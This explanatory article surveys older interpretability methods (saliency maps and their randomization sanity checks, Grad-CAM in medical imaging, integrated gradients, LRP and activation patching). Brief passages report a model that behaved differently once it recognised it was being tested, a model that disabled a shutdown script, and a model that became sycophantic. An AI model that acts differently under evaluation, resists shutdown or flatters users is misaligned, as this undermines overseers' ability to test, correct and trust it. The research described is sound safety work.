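# What became of saliency maps, concept activation vectors, network dissection and other interpretability methods from before large language models

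## What the older methods tried to explain, and two readings of their record

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to work out why a neural network produces the outputs it does. This is hard because a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs are good, and nobody can simply read from those numbers what the network has learned. Between about 2013 and 2022, researchers built a first generation of tools for this problem, many of them for networks that classify images. Some tools drew heat maps over a photograph, some labeled single neurons or found vectors for concepts such as "striped", and some synthesized pictures that activate a neuron as strongly as possible. Toward the end of the period, researchers also ran experiments to trace where a language model stores a fact. Several of these tools later did badly in tests. Others are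 still used, sometimes under new names, and researchers disagree about how to sum up the record.

The effort is older than deep learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that small networks can learn representations that spread a concept across several units. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman followed the internal state of a network as it processed a sentence word by word. After 2012, networks became good enough for people to want to use them.

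### The parts of a network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. An activation is one of those results, and a neuron (or unit) is the position in the list where it appears. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 on its two inputs might output the weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.3 would then give an activation of 0.7. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. In image networks, "neuron" usually means a whole channel, which is one small filter that slides over the picture and produces a number at each position. The last layer outputs scores, one per category in an image classifier, or one per possible next word or word fragment in a language model.

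A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as one number feeding into it changes. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the "dog" score by 0.02, the gradient of the score at that pixel is about 2. Training a network requires computing gradients, so the same software can also compute the gradient for every pixel at once, with little computation. This partly explains why so many of the early methods use gradients.

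A layer's activations form a vector, and a direction in the space of these vectors is a weighted mix of neurons. Researchers care about directions because a concept may not have its own neuron. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 lay guide from Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example in which "cat" corresponds to neurons 1 and 2 being active together, "chair" to 1 and 3, and "bread" to 2 and 3. Each concept has its own direction, but neuron 1 alone is a poor guide because it is active for both cats and chairs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

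A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to detect some property. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of a probe that labels the part of speech of each word in a short sentence about a cat, using only the language model's activations. Suppose the cat direction in a three-neuron network is (0.8, 0, 0.35), the numbers in Astral Codex Ten's example. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) then score 0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.70, activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0) score 0.08, and a threshold between the two scores separates cat from not-cat. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the layer, but not that the network uses it.

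Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and again on "The Colosseum is in the city of", then copies the activations at one layer and one word from the first run into the second. If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, it depends on something at that layer and word.

The last tool on this list, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), belongs to the period after 2022, but much of the argument about the older methods involves it. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zeros, and then reconstructs the originals from that list. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will stand for one thing. In a model with 512 neurons, they found a feature that seemed to stand for God. According to Astral Codex Ten,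 closer inspection showed that a feature of this sort might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring passage, and sometimes on text with no logical connection to the label.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "ambulance". A researcher could ask which part of the picture mattered. An attribution is a score for how much each piece of the input contributed to the label, and a saliency map is a heat map of the attributions for every pixel. The researcher could also ask what a neuron or direction inside the network represents, such as flashing lights or the color red. A third question is where the network makes the decision, meaning which layers or components would change the label if altered.

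Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A heat map centered on a red cross does not show whether the network has an internal representation of crosses in general. A neuron that responds reliably to crosses may have no influence on the "ambulance" score. Patching may locate the layer where the label flips without showing what that layer encodes. A fair amount of the disappointment with the older methods came from mistaking an answer to one question for an answer to another.

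Davies and Khakzar draw similar lines and compare the change in emphasis to one in psychology. Saliency methods explain a particular output in terms of the input, much as behaviorists explained conduct by stimulus and response. Newer work studies what a network represents and what operations it performs on those representations, as psychologists began to do with minds in the 1960s. Identifying an operation is harder than locating it, since someone can find the right layer and still not know what it computes. Davies and Khakzar do not think the newer questions make the older one obsolete. A doctor who has to act on a diagnosis still has reason to ask why the system gave it for that patient.

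An answer to any of the three questions can look plausible to people without being faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. A heat map that highlights a dog's face will satisfy almost any viewer, because viewers know what dogs look like, but their satisfaction is not evidence about the network.

### How the field split

People often call the older work "explainable AI" and the newer work "mechanistic interpretability". Explainable AI here mostly means techniques for explaining a trained model's individual decisions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) names saliency maps, LIME and SHAP among the prominent examples. LIME and SHAP score the input features of any model without looking inside it. Mechanistic interpretability studies the model's internals. The distinction is real, but the border between the two has an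 odd history, which Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe in *Mechanistic?*.

Around 2020, they write, image classification was the default subject of machine learning. At ICML 2020, one of the field's main conferences, more than three times as many papers referred to the leading computer vision conference as to any of the main language conferences. In vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency. Researchers on language models worked separately, using probes, maps of attention (the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words), studies of single neurons and some causal interventions. They had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018.

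Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for a series of posts on circuits, small sets of components and connections inside an image network that account for a behavior. He has since confirmed that he chose the term to set this work apart from saliency methods, which were losing credibility at the time. Researchers had found, for instance, that some saliency maps barely changed when they randomized the network's weights. The circuits researchers compared their work to reverse engineering a compiled program, an approach that was new in computer vision. But several of them then moved to Anthropic and in 2021 switched to language models, where, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, their goals and methods directly continued those of researchers already in the field.

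The two groups hardly knew each other. Until mid-2023 the newcomers, many of whom came to the subject through worries about catastrophic AI risk, published mostly on forums such as LessWrong and talked on Discord and Slack. When their papers began to reach conferences, language researchers complained in public that they were reinventing probing and other familiar tools. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, also traced activation patching to a 2022 paper on editing facts, although two teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits the quarrel with pushing both sides to re-examine their methods.

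Saphra and Wiegreffe found that by 2024 the word "mechanistic" had at least four meanings, from a strict one (research that identifies causal steps inside a model) to a loose one that covers the whole field. Gradient-based attribution, which Olah's term was supposed to exclude, had come back as a tool of mechanistic interpretability. So changes in name are weak evidence that a method is new or that an old one has gone.

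### The case that little lasted

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, read the record as a series of disappointments that yielded roughly nothing overall. They cite five cases that had raised excitement. Feature visualization, which synthesizes images that activate a neuron, produced striking pictures, but the neurons often responded to several unrelated things, and pictures that weren't hand-picked were hard to interpret. Saliency maps looked right but failed the randomization test. In BERT, an early language model, a neuron that seemed to respond to one pattern of sentences responded to a different one when researchers switched datasets. A DeepMind team spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performs a single task, but the components the team identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.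 SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that this should have been expected. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, but people want an explanation they can hold in their heads, perhaps a paragraph. If an explanation that short captured the model's behavior, the model could presumably have been far smaller. Any summary therefore leaves out the many rare cases where safety problems tend to arise. They think AI researchers should start from higher-level patterns, just as meteorologists study weather without tracking individual molecules. They recommend representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons at once.

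Some alignment researchers make a related complaint about method. They argue that saliency maps, neuron dissection and SAEs each surged and then stalled because interpretability has no benchmark that shows when an account of a network's insides is wrong. A bad idea for an image classifier, by contrast, quickly shows up as low accuracy. The standard cautionary example is from 2017, when Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the usual analyses of neuroscience to an old microprocessor whose workings engineers understand completely. The results looked plausible but missed how the chip works.

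The list of five mixes general methods with single studies and leaves out linear probes and activation patching, which limits what it can prove. It also counts saliency maps as a failure of mechanistic interpretability, a field that took its name to distance itself from them. Critics can reply that the distance did little good if methods on both sides failed in similar ways. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a longtime researcher on language models, welcomed a paper on reading and controlling models at the level of representations but complained, in a post that tagged Hendrycks, that it ignored about five years of earlier work on the subject. If the complaint is fair, the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend instead also has roots in the older literature. These objections don't show that the five listed cases succeeded.

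### The case that the ideas were absorbed

On the other reading, the grand claims failed but many of the methods stayed in use. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Nanda and seven colleagues, is the best-known statement of the practical side of this view, and it concedes much to the critics. The team had stopped aiming to reverse engineer whole networks after disappointing attempts. It now picks a concrete task, measures progress on it, and begins with the simplest methods: prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, linear probes, and steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs.

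Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behavior in the company's alignment tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become good at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations. Misaligned behavior then reappeared at a rate of about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, despite the effort the field had spent on them. The post flags a possible confounder, that the direction might itself have contained something related to misalignment and so have produced the behavior it seemed to uncover, though its authors doubt this. They also class the work as a use of model internals for control, not as interpretability. The result is good evidence that a simple tool is useful, but it does much less to show that anyone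 understands the model.

Sometimes the simplest method is to read what the model writes rather than inspect its internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script in an experiment, the DeepMind team read its written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority. The model then complied every time. This method may be getting less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes tools that inspect activations more urgent. Lindsey's team, too, has shifted from trying to decompose networks completely to work that should help with safety within about 18 months.

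The historical argument is that current methods descend from older ones. Barez and colleagues point out that SAEs build on decades of work on sparse coding, and the disputes over attention maps repeated earlier ones over saliency. Saphra and Wiegreffe connect steering vectors to the discovery in the early 2010s that adding and subtracting word vectors could solve analogies. Probes are still used under their old name, and Astral Codex Ten calls them a workhorse and describes their use in Anthropic's published safety report on a recent model. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) adds that analysis has improved models since at least 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new attribution method to develop a state-of-the-art image classifier. But Potts, though mostly enthusiastic about interpretability, could not name a case where it had made AI safer.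 When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it through further training and changes to its instructions.

### Four possible fates

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Hendrycks and Hiscott ask whether a technique delivered the understanding its promoters promised, while the DeepMind team mostly asks whether it helps with a task today, so a method can fail the first test and pass the second. "Absorbed" is also a loose term, since a generous reader can find a descendant for almost any method. It helps to take the methods one at a time and sort them somewhat strictly into four outcomes.

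A method is still used if researchers apply it to current models under its own name and for roughly its original purpose. It counts as absorbed under another name if a newer method performs the same operation, or one that differs in ways a reader can state; a shared goal is not enough. It has been kept as a test or baseline if people don't rely on it for explanations but expect new methods to pass it or beat it. It has been dropped if work on current models doesn't use it in any of these ways.

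Researchers can abandon claims about a method and still use its procedure. With gradient attribution, for example, they gave up much of what they had believed about saliency maps of images, but a few years later they were computing gradients inside language models.

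## Saliency maps for images and the randomization test

The common saliency methods for images start from the gradient of a class score and process it in different ways. Some of this processing makes a map easier to read, and some also makes the map depend less on the network, which is hard to notice by looking at it. In 2018, researchers at Google Brain and Berkeley published a simple test that could reveal this problem, and much of the later debate about saliency maps is about that test.

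### How the maps work

Take an image x, written as a list of pixel values, and let S(x) be the network's score for one class, such as "dog". The plain gradient map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

which is the gradient of the score at every pixel. Software computes it in one backward pass, starting at the score and working back layer by layer to the pixels. A researcher can then draw only the size of each number, or use two colors to show its sign as well. That choice turned out to matter.

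The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel, which isn't quite the same as how much each pixel contributes. If the score is S = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the gradient is (3, −2) for every image, even one in which x₁ is zero and adds nothing. In deep networks, gradients are also noisy, so the maps tend to look like scattered dots. And when a network is already confident, a slight change to an important pixel may barely move the score, which researchers call saturation. Two variants try to correct for saturation. Gradient-times-input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients does the same after averaging the gradient over a series of images running from a blank one to the real one.

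SmoothGrad, which Daniel Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with the dots by averaging. The researcher adds random noise to the image, computes a map, repeats this N times and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) Σ E(x + gᵢ)

Each gᵢ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. E can be the plain gradient or any other map, so SmoothGrad is a wrapper for other methods.

Guided backpropagation, from a 2014 paper by Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues, changes the backward pass itself. Many image networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In ordinary backpropagation, the signal R coming down from the layer above passes through a ReLU unit if that unit was active for this image, and stops there if it was not. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition:

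R below = R above, if the unit was active and R above > 0; otherwise 0

For example, if three active units receive signals of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.1, ordinary backpropagation passes on all three, while guided backpropagation changes the −0.4 to 0. Repeating this at every layer produces crisp pictures that resemble line drawings. But they are not gradients of the score, because the true gradient includes the negative signals.

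Grad-CAM, by Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues (2016), stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Each channel k of that layer produces a small grid of activations, Aₖ. The method first gives each channel a weight, the average gradient of the score over the Z positions of its grid, and then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

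Suppose two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A position where their activations are 4 and 3 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. A position with activations 1 and 5 gets −0.5, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. Grad-CAM then stretches the grid over the image, so the map is coarse. With a 10 × 10 grid and a 320 × 320 image, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the stretched map, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map.

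Some networks average each channel of the last layer over all positions and then take a weighted sum to get the class score. In these networks, the values in the Grad-CAM map, before negative ones are removed, add up to that score, apart from a constant and a scale factor, as Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria explain in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). The map therefore shows where in the last layer the evidence for the class is, but not what that evidence is. Each position in that layer also draws on a large area of the image.

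### The experiments of 2018

Nobody knows what the correct saliency map for a photograph is, so for years the look of the maps strongly influenced which methods people used. Almost everyone, for example, thinks guided backpropagation's maps look better than the plain gradient's. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found a way to test the methods without knowing the correct map. A map can help someone debug a network only if it depends on that network, so they damaged the network in a controlled way and checked whether the map changed.

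In the cascading version of the test, they replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, then those of the next layer down as well, and so on to the bottom, recomputing the map at each stage. The cascade took 17 stages on their main network, Inception v3, which was trained on ImageNet photographs. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, to see which layers a method depended on. They repeated the work with smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

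In another test, the researchers scrambled the training labels instead of the weights, so that a picture of a 0 might be labeled 7. They trained networks on these labels until accuracy on the training images passed 95%. A network can reach that accuracy only by memorizing the labels, and these networks did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared these networks' saliency maps for a fixed set of test images with the maps from a network trained on the true labels.

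They measured the similarity between maps in four ways. The first two used Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels, once with the signs of the scores and once with absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches for brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in each part of the two maps. As a check, they also compared real maps with random noise, and all four measures were close to zero.

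The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed both when the weights were randomized and when the network was trained on scrambled labels. Scrambled labels also changed SmoothGrad maps built on the gradient. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because randomizing the weights left their maps essentially unchanged on every network and dataset. In one example from a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the map made after all the weights were randomized. Scrambled labels did change the guided backpropagation maps of MNIST digits, but the maps still gave positive scores to most of the digit, even though the network could not recognize digits.

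For gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, the test result depends on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of the cascade, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The same pixels kept large scores, but whether they counted for or against the class had become arbitrary. This is probably because both methods multiply by the image. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the image still dominated the result. In MNIST, for example, the background is zero and stays zero whatever multiplies it.

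Although Grad-CAM passed, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar through the cascade, measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed. Later evidence supports the pass. When Chapagai and colleagues randomized only the final layer of a chest X-ray network, the rank correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps averaged 0.03.

### Edges, and how the result grew in the telling

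The 2018 paper also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an algorithm that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no neural network and no training, yet its output closely resembled guided backpropagation maps. People expect a bird classifier to use roughly the outline of the bird, so they can easily mistake a drawing of edges for an explanation of the classifier's decision.

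Adebayo and colleagues explained why this happens by analyzing a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a gray image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform area the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, which changes the gradient, so edges appear in the map even when the filter is random. They suggested, but did not prove, that something similar happens in deep networks. They also cited theoretical work by Weili Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

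Adebayo and colleagues described their work as a step toward better evaluation and said explicitly that it was not a verdict on existing methods. Later summaries often lost the distinction between methods. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) mentions only that "many" proposed methods fail. Hendrycks and Hiscott, in their list of disappointments, attribute the failure to saliency maps in general. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) is more careful and reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. Those two were the plainest method and the one that medical researchers now use most, so it is misleading to say that saliency maps failed. More accurately, two popular methods failed and two passed, and how good the maps looked did not indicate which methods would pass.

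### Is the test fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could have produced the failures. Because an MNIST picture contains only a digit, a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may respond mostly to the digit too. Similar maps for the two networks would then not be evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs, which tend to have one centered object, could cause the same problem. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests it on.

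So they built tasks in which the correct map should differ from the one a random network gives. In one, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the picture from a certain group of classes determined the label. The trained network was correct about 77% of the time. For this network, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso, but for a random network they highlighted both pictures. In another task, the network had to name either a digit or the shape drawn beside it, and both methods again highlighted the correct object.

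Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye from examples, a kind of evidence the original paper warned about. Their examples are still enough to refute that paper's strongest claim, that methods such as guided backpropagation are independent of the model. The practical worry remains, because most users have ordinary photographs, and on those guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for a trained network as for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that if nearly every method passes a carefully designed version of the test, the test is too weak to help people choose among them.

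Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the randomization test in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. Their results suggest that some methods fail it because they alter gradients during backpropagation. For every method they tried that leaves gradients unaltered, the maps changed when the model's weights were randomized.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a different objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, starting from a conflict between two kinds of test. Using 1,000 ImageNet images, they blurred the 30 patches that a map scored highest, one after another, and measured how far the network's prediction fell. The prediction should fall quickly if the map is faithful. Guided backpropagation did clearly better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients,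 although it does badly on the randomization test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels, also did clearly better than those three methods.

Part of their explanation concerns noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a patch in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor, and with it the similarity, very small. A method that draws random dots would therefore get an excellent score, since its maps change completely every time. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of the plain gradient's success may come from this and not from any faithfulness to the network.

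The rest of the explanation is that randomizing the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake relevant, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after the randomization. Units with large activations also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues proved a formula for the chance that, with random weights, a group of weakly active units contributes more to a unit above than a group of strongly active ones. For groups of equal size and a tenfold difference in activation, that chance is about 3%. Networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, change even less. When the team randomized one layer of such a network, its class scores still correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar.

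Binder and several of the coauthors had helped to introduce LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome. They acknowledge that blurring patches creates unnatural images and is not a perfect test. Blurring also removes edges, so a map that mostly traces edges might do fairly well for that reason alone. The argument about intact lower layers weakens near the end of the cascade, when no trained layers remain, because guided backpropagation maps barely changed even then. The point about noise is harder to answer, and it means that a lower similarity score is not evidence of a better method. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to detect whether randomization affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also note that integrated gradients passes once researchers keep the signs, which agrees with the signed correlations of 2018.

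### Maps that change when the decision does not

A map can also be too sensitive, changing even when the network's decision stays the same. Adebayo and colleagues cite two demonstrations from 2017 that people can manipulate saliency maps. Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou made tiny changes to images that moved the highlighted regions without changing the predicted label. Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues changed the network and its inputs together so that the two changes canceled out in the network's output but still altered some maps.

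The Kindermans result can be shown with a network whose first step is to compute w·x + b. If we add a constant c to the input and replace b with b − w·c, every later activation stays the same, and so does the plain gradient. But gradient-times-input now multiplies the gradient by x + c instead of x, so its map changes, even though the new network produces the same output for each shifted picture as the old one did for the original. Anyone who uses such a method therefore has to decide what counts as zero, which isn't obvious in a photograph. Black is the usual choice, but black pixels can be important evidence.

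The two results matter for different uses of saliency maps. A hospital probably doesn't have to worry about someone adjusting X-rays to move a heat map. Manipulation would matter more if a company had to show a regulator saliency maps as proof that its model ignores a forbidden feature, because the company would have the motive and the means to alter them.

### Heat maps in hospitals

Saliency maps are most clearly still in use in medical imaging. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024. In 305 of them, researchers explained an already trained model, most often with some kind of picture. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counted 76 uses of explanation methods, of which 36 were Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM and its close relatives were also the most frequent family of methods in *Explainable Artificial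 Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*.

The other methods have smaller roles. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), researchers who study tissue slides use the plain gradient map as a baseline for newer methods, and commonly apply SmoothGrad to Grad-CAM or integrated gradients. *A Systematic Study of Deep Learning Models and xAI Methods* (2025), on MRI scans, rates Guided Grad-CAM's heat maps the most visually precise of those compared. The researchers chose Grad-CAM instead, saying that guided backpropagation's modified units might disturb the pretrained networks. They did not give the method's failure on the randomization test seven years earlier as a reason.

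Grad-CAM usually does much worse than experts when researchers compare its maps with expert annotations. A common measure is the hit rate, the share of cases in which the highest point of the map falls inside the area a radiologist marked. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) tested ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays from Stanford. Grad-CAM's average hit rate was 0.376, against 0.814 for a radiologist. The gap was wider for an enlarged heart, at 0.376 against 0.972, but Grad-CAM did about as well as the radiologist on consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. On X-rays from the same collection, Chapagai and colleagues measured 0.575 for a convolutional network and 0.381 for a vision transformer, against 0.888 for radiologists. For breast X-rays, Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*,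 cite a benchmark in which Grad-CAM and two variants scored between 0.30 and 0.41.

A low hit rate doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. Wienholt and colleagues describe a hypothetical fracture detector that relies on the small "R" or "L" that technicians place on X-rays, because every fracture in its training data came with an "R". A faithful map would highlight the letter and score zero, while a map that highlighted random bones would sometimes hit a fracture and score higher. Something similar happened in their own data when a network wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung. Grad-CAM and the other maps they tried all highlighted a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. The maps missed the area where a radiologist would look, but they revealed the network's shortcut.

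By the same reasoning, close agreement with experts is weak evidence of faithfulness. In *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), on prostate tissue, gradient-based relatives of Grad-CAM agreed with pathologists' annotations better than the other fast methods did. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, the intensity of Grad-CAM maps correlated at 0.66 to 0.89 with features that experts had marked by hand, and in 87% of evaluations the experts reported more trust after seeing the explanation. The researchers caution that these results don't show how the network reached its answer. If the maps are only plausible, more trust could even be harmful.

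Few studies have tested whether heat maps improve doctors' decisions. Pesapane and colleagues found no reader study among 14 papers on mammography. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM reached a hit rate of 0.91 and that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw the maps. But the radiologists had already read the same scans without the maps, so some or all of the gain could come from the second look. Chapagai and colleagues cite a 2023 randomized study in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

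Their own study tests whether a map can at least warn that a particular diagnosis is wrong. They trained two networks on X-rays from a US government hospital and examined 303,768 decisions by each network on X-rays from that hospital and from hospitals in California and Hanoi. For each decision, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest rather than the background or the edges of the film. They checked how well this measure distinguished correct positive findings from false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the original hospital, the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps scored 0.484, because the maps for false alarms concentrated on the chest about as much as those for correct findings. The network's confidence, meaning the distance between its output and the cutoff for a positive finding, scored 0.646.

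Adding the maps to a detector that already used confidence never improved it by more than about 0.01, and in Hanoi it made the detector for the convolutional network worse. At the original hospital, maps more concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps went with fewer errors. Much of this reversal probably came from the different mix of findings at the two hospitals, but a hospital installing such a system wouldn't know its own mix in advance. LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar reversal, so the problem wasn't specific to Grad-CAM.

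Grad-CAM had passed the randomization test, which checks that maps depend on what the network has learned, but these maps were still of almost no use for catching the network's mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues advise hospitals to use their labeled cases to adjust the network's cutoffs instead. With its old cutoffs, the convolutional network detected less than 1% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the Californian hospital, down from 42% at the hospital where it was trained, although it still did fairly well at ranking patients with the condition above those without it.

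## Gradient attribution inside language models

Researchers studying language models adapted the gradient calculations behind saliency maps, applying them to parts of the network instead of pixels. They wanted to know which components produce a given answer, and a large model has too many to test one at a time. Much of the mathematics came from two older methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

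### Two ways to divide up an output

Integrated gradients deals with saturation, which a function of a single number is enough to illustrate:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the plain gradient and gradient-times-input both assign x an attribution of 0. But the whole output of 1 depends on x, because f(0) = 0.

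In 2017, Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x, and then multiplying by the distance:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). In general, the attributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

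Software can sample the gradient at only a limited number of points. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the average gradient in the example is 0.4 and the attribution comes out as 0.8 instead of 1. More points reduce the error, but each requires another backward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as noisy and computationally demanding in deep models. Completeness also does not guarantee that attributions will predict a model's behavior. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 theorem by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients, in some cases do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model will respond to changes in its input.

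LRP, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, needs no baseline. It starts with the output score, calls this the relevance of the output, and hands it down one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it, where a contribution is an activation a times a weight w:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 0.9 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, they receive 0.6 and 0.3. If they contributed 3 and −1, they receive 1.35 and −0.45, which also add up to 0.9. The total relevance therefore stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what goes to constant terms. Many other ways of dividing 0.9 would also satisfy this conservation rule, so conservation alone doesn't make an attribution faithful. Other versions of LRP suppress small, noisy contributions or favor positive ones.

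### From pixels to components

A language model alternates between attention heads, which copy information from earlier words, and MLP blocks, which are layers of ordinary neurons. Each adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

Researchers often test methods on indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A second prompt swaps the roles, so Mary gives the apple and the answer is "John". The usual measure is the logit difference L, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other. If a component's activations are a in the first run and a′ in the second, activation patching replaces a with a′ and records the change in L.

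Attribution patching estimates this change without running the patched model. Treat L as a function of the component's activations and write δ = a′ − a. A Taylor expansion gives

L(a + δ) − L(a) = δ · ∇L(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + …

where ∇L(a) is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, the change in activation times the gradient:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇L(a)

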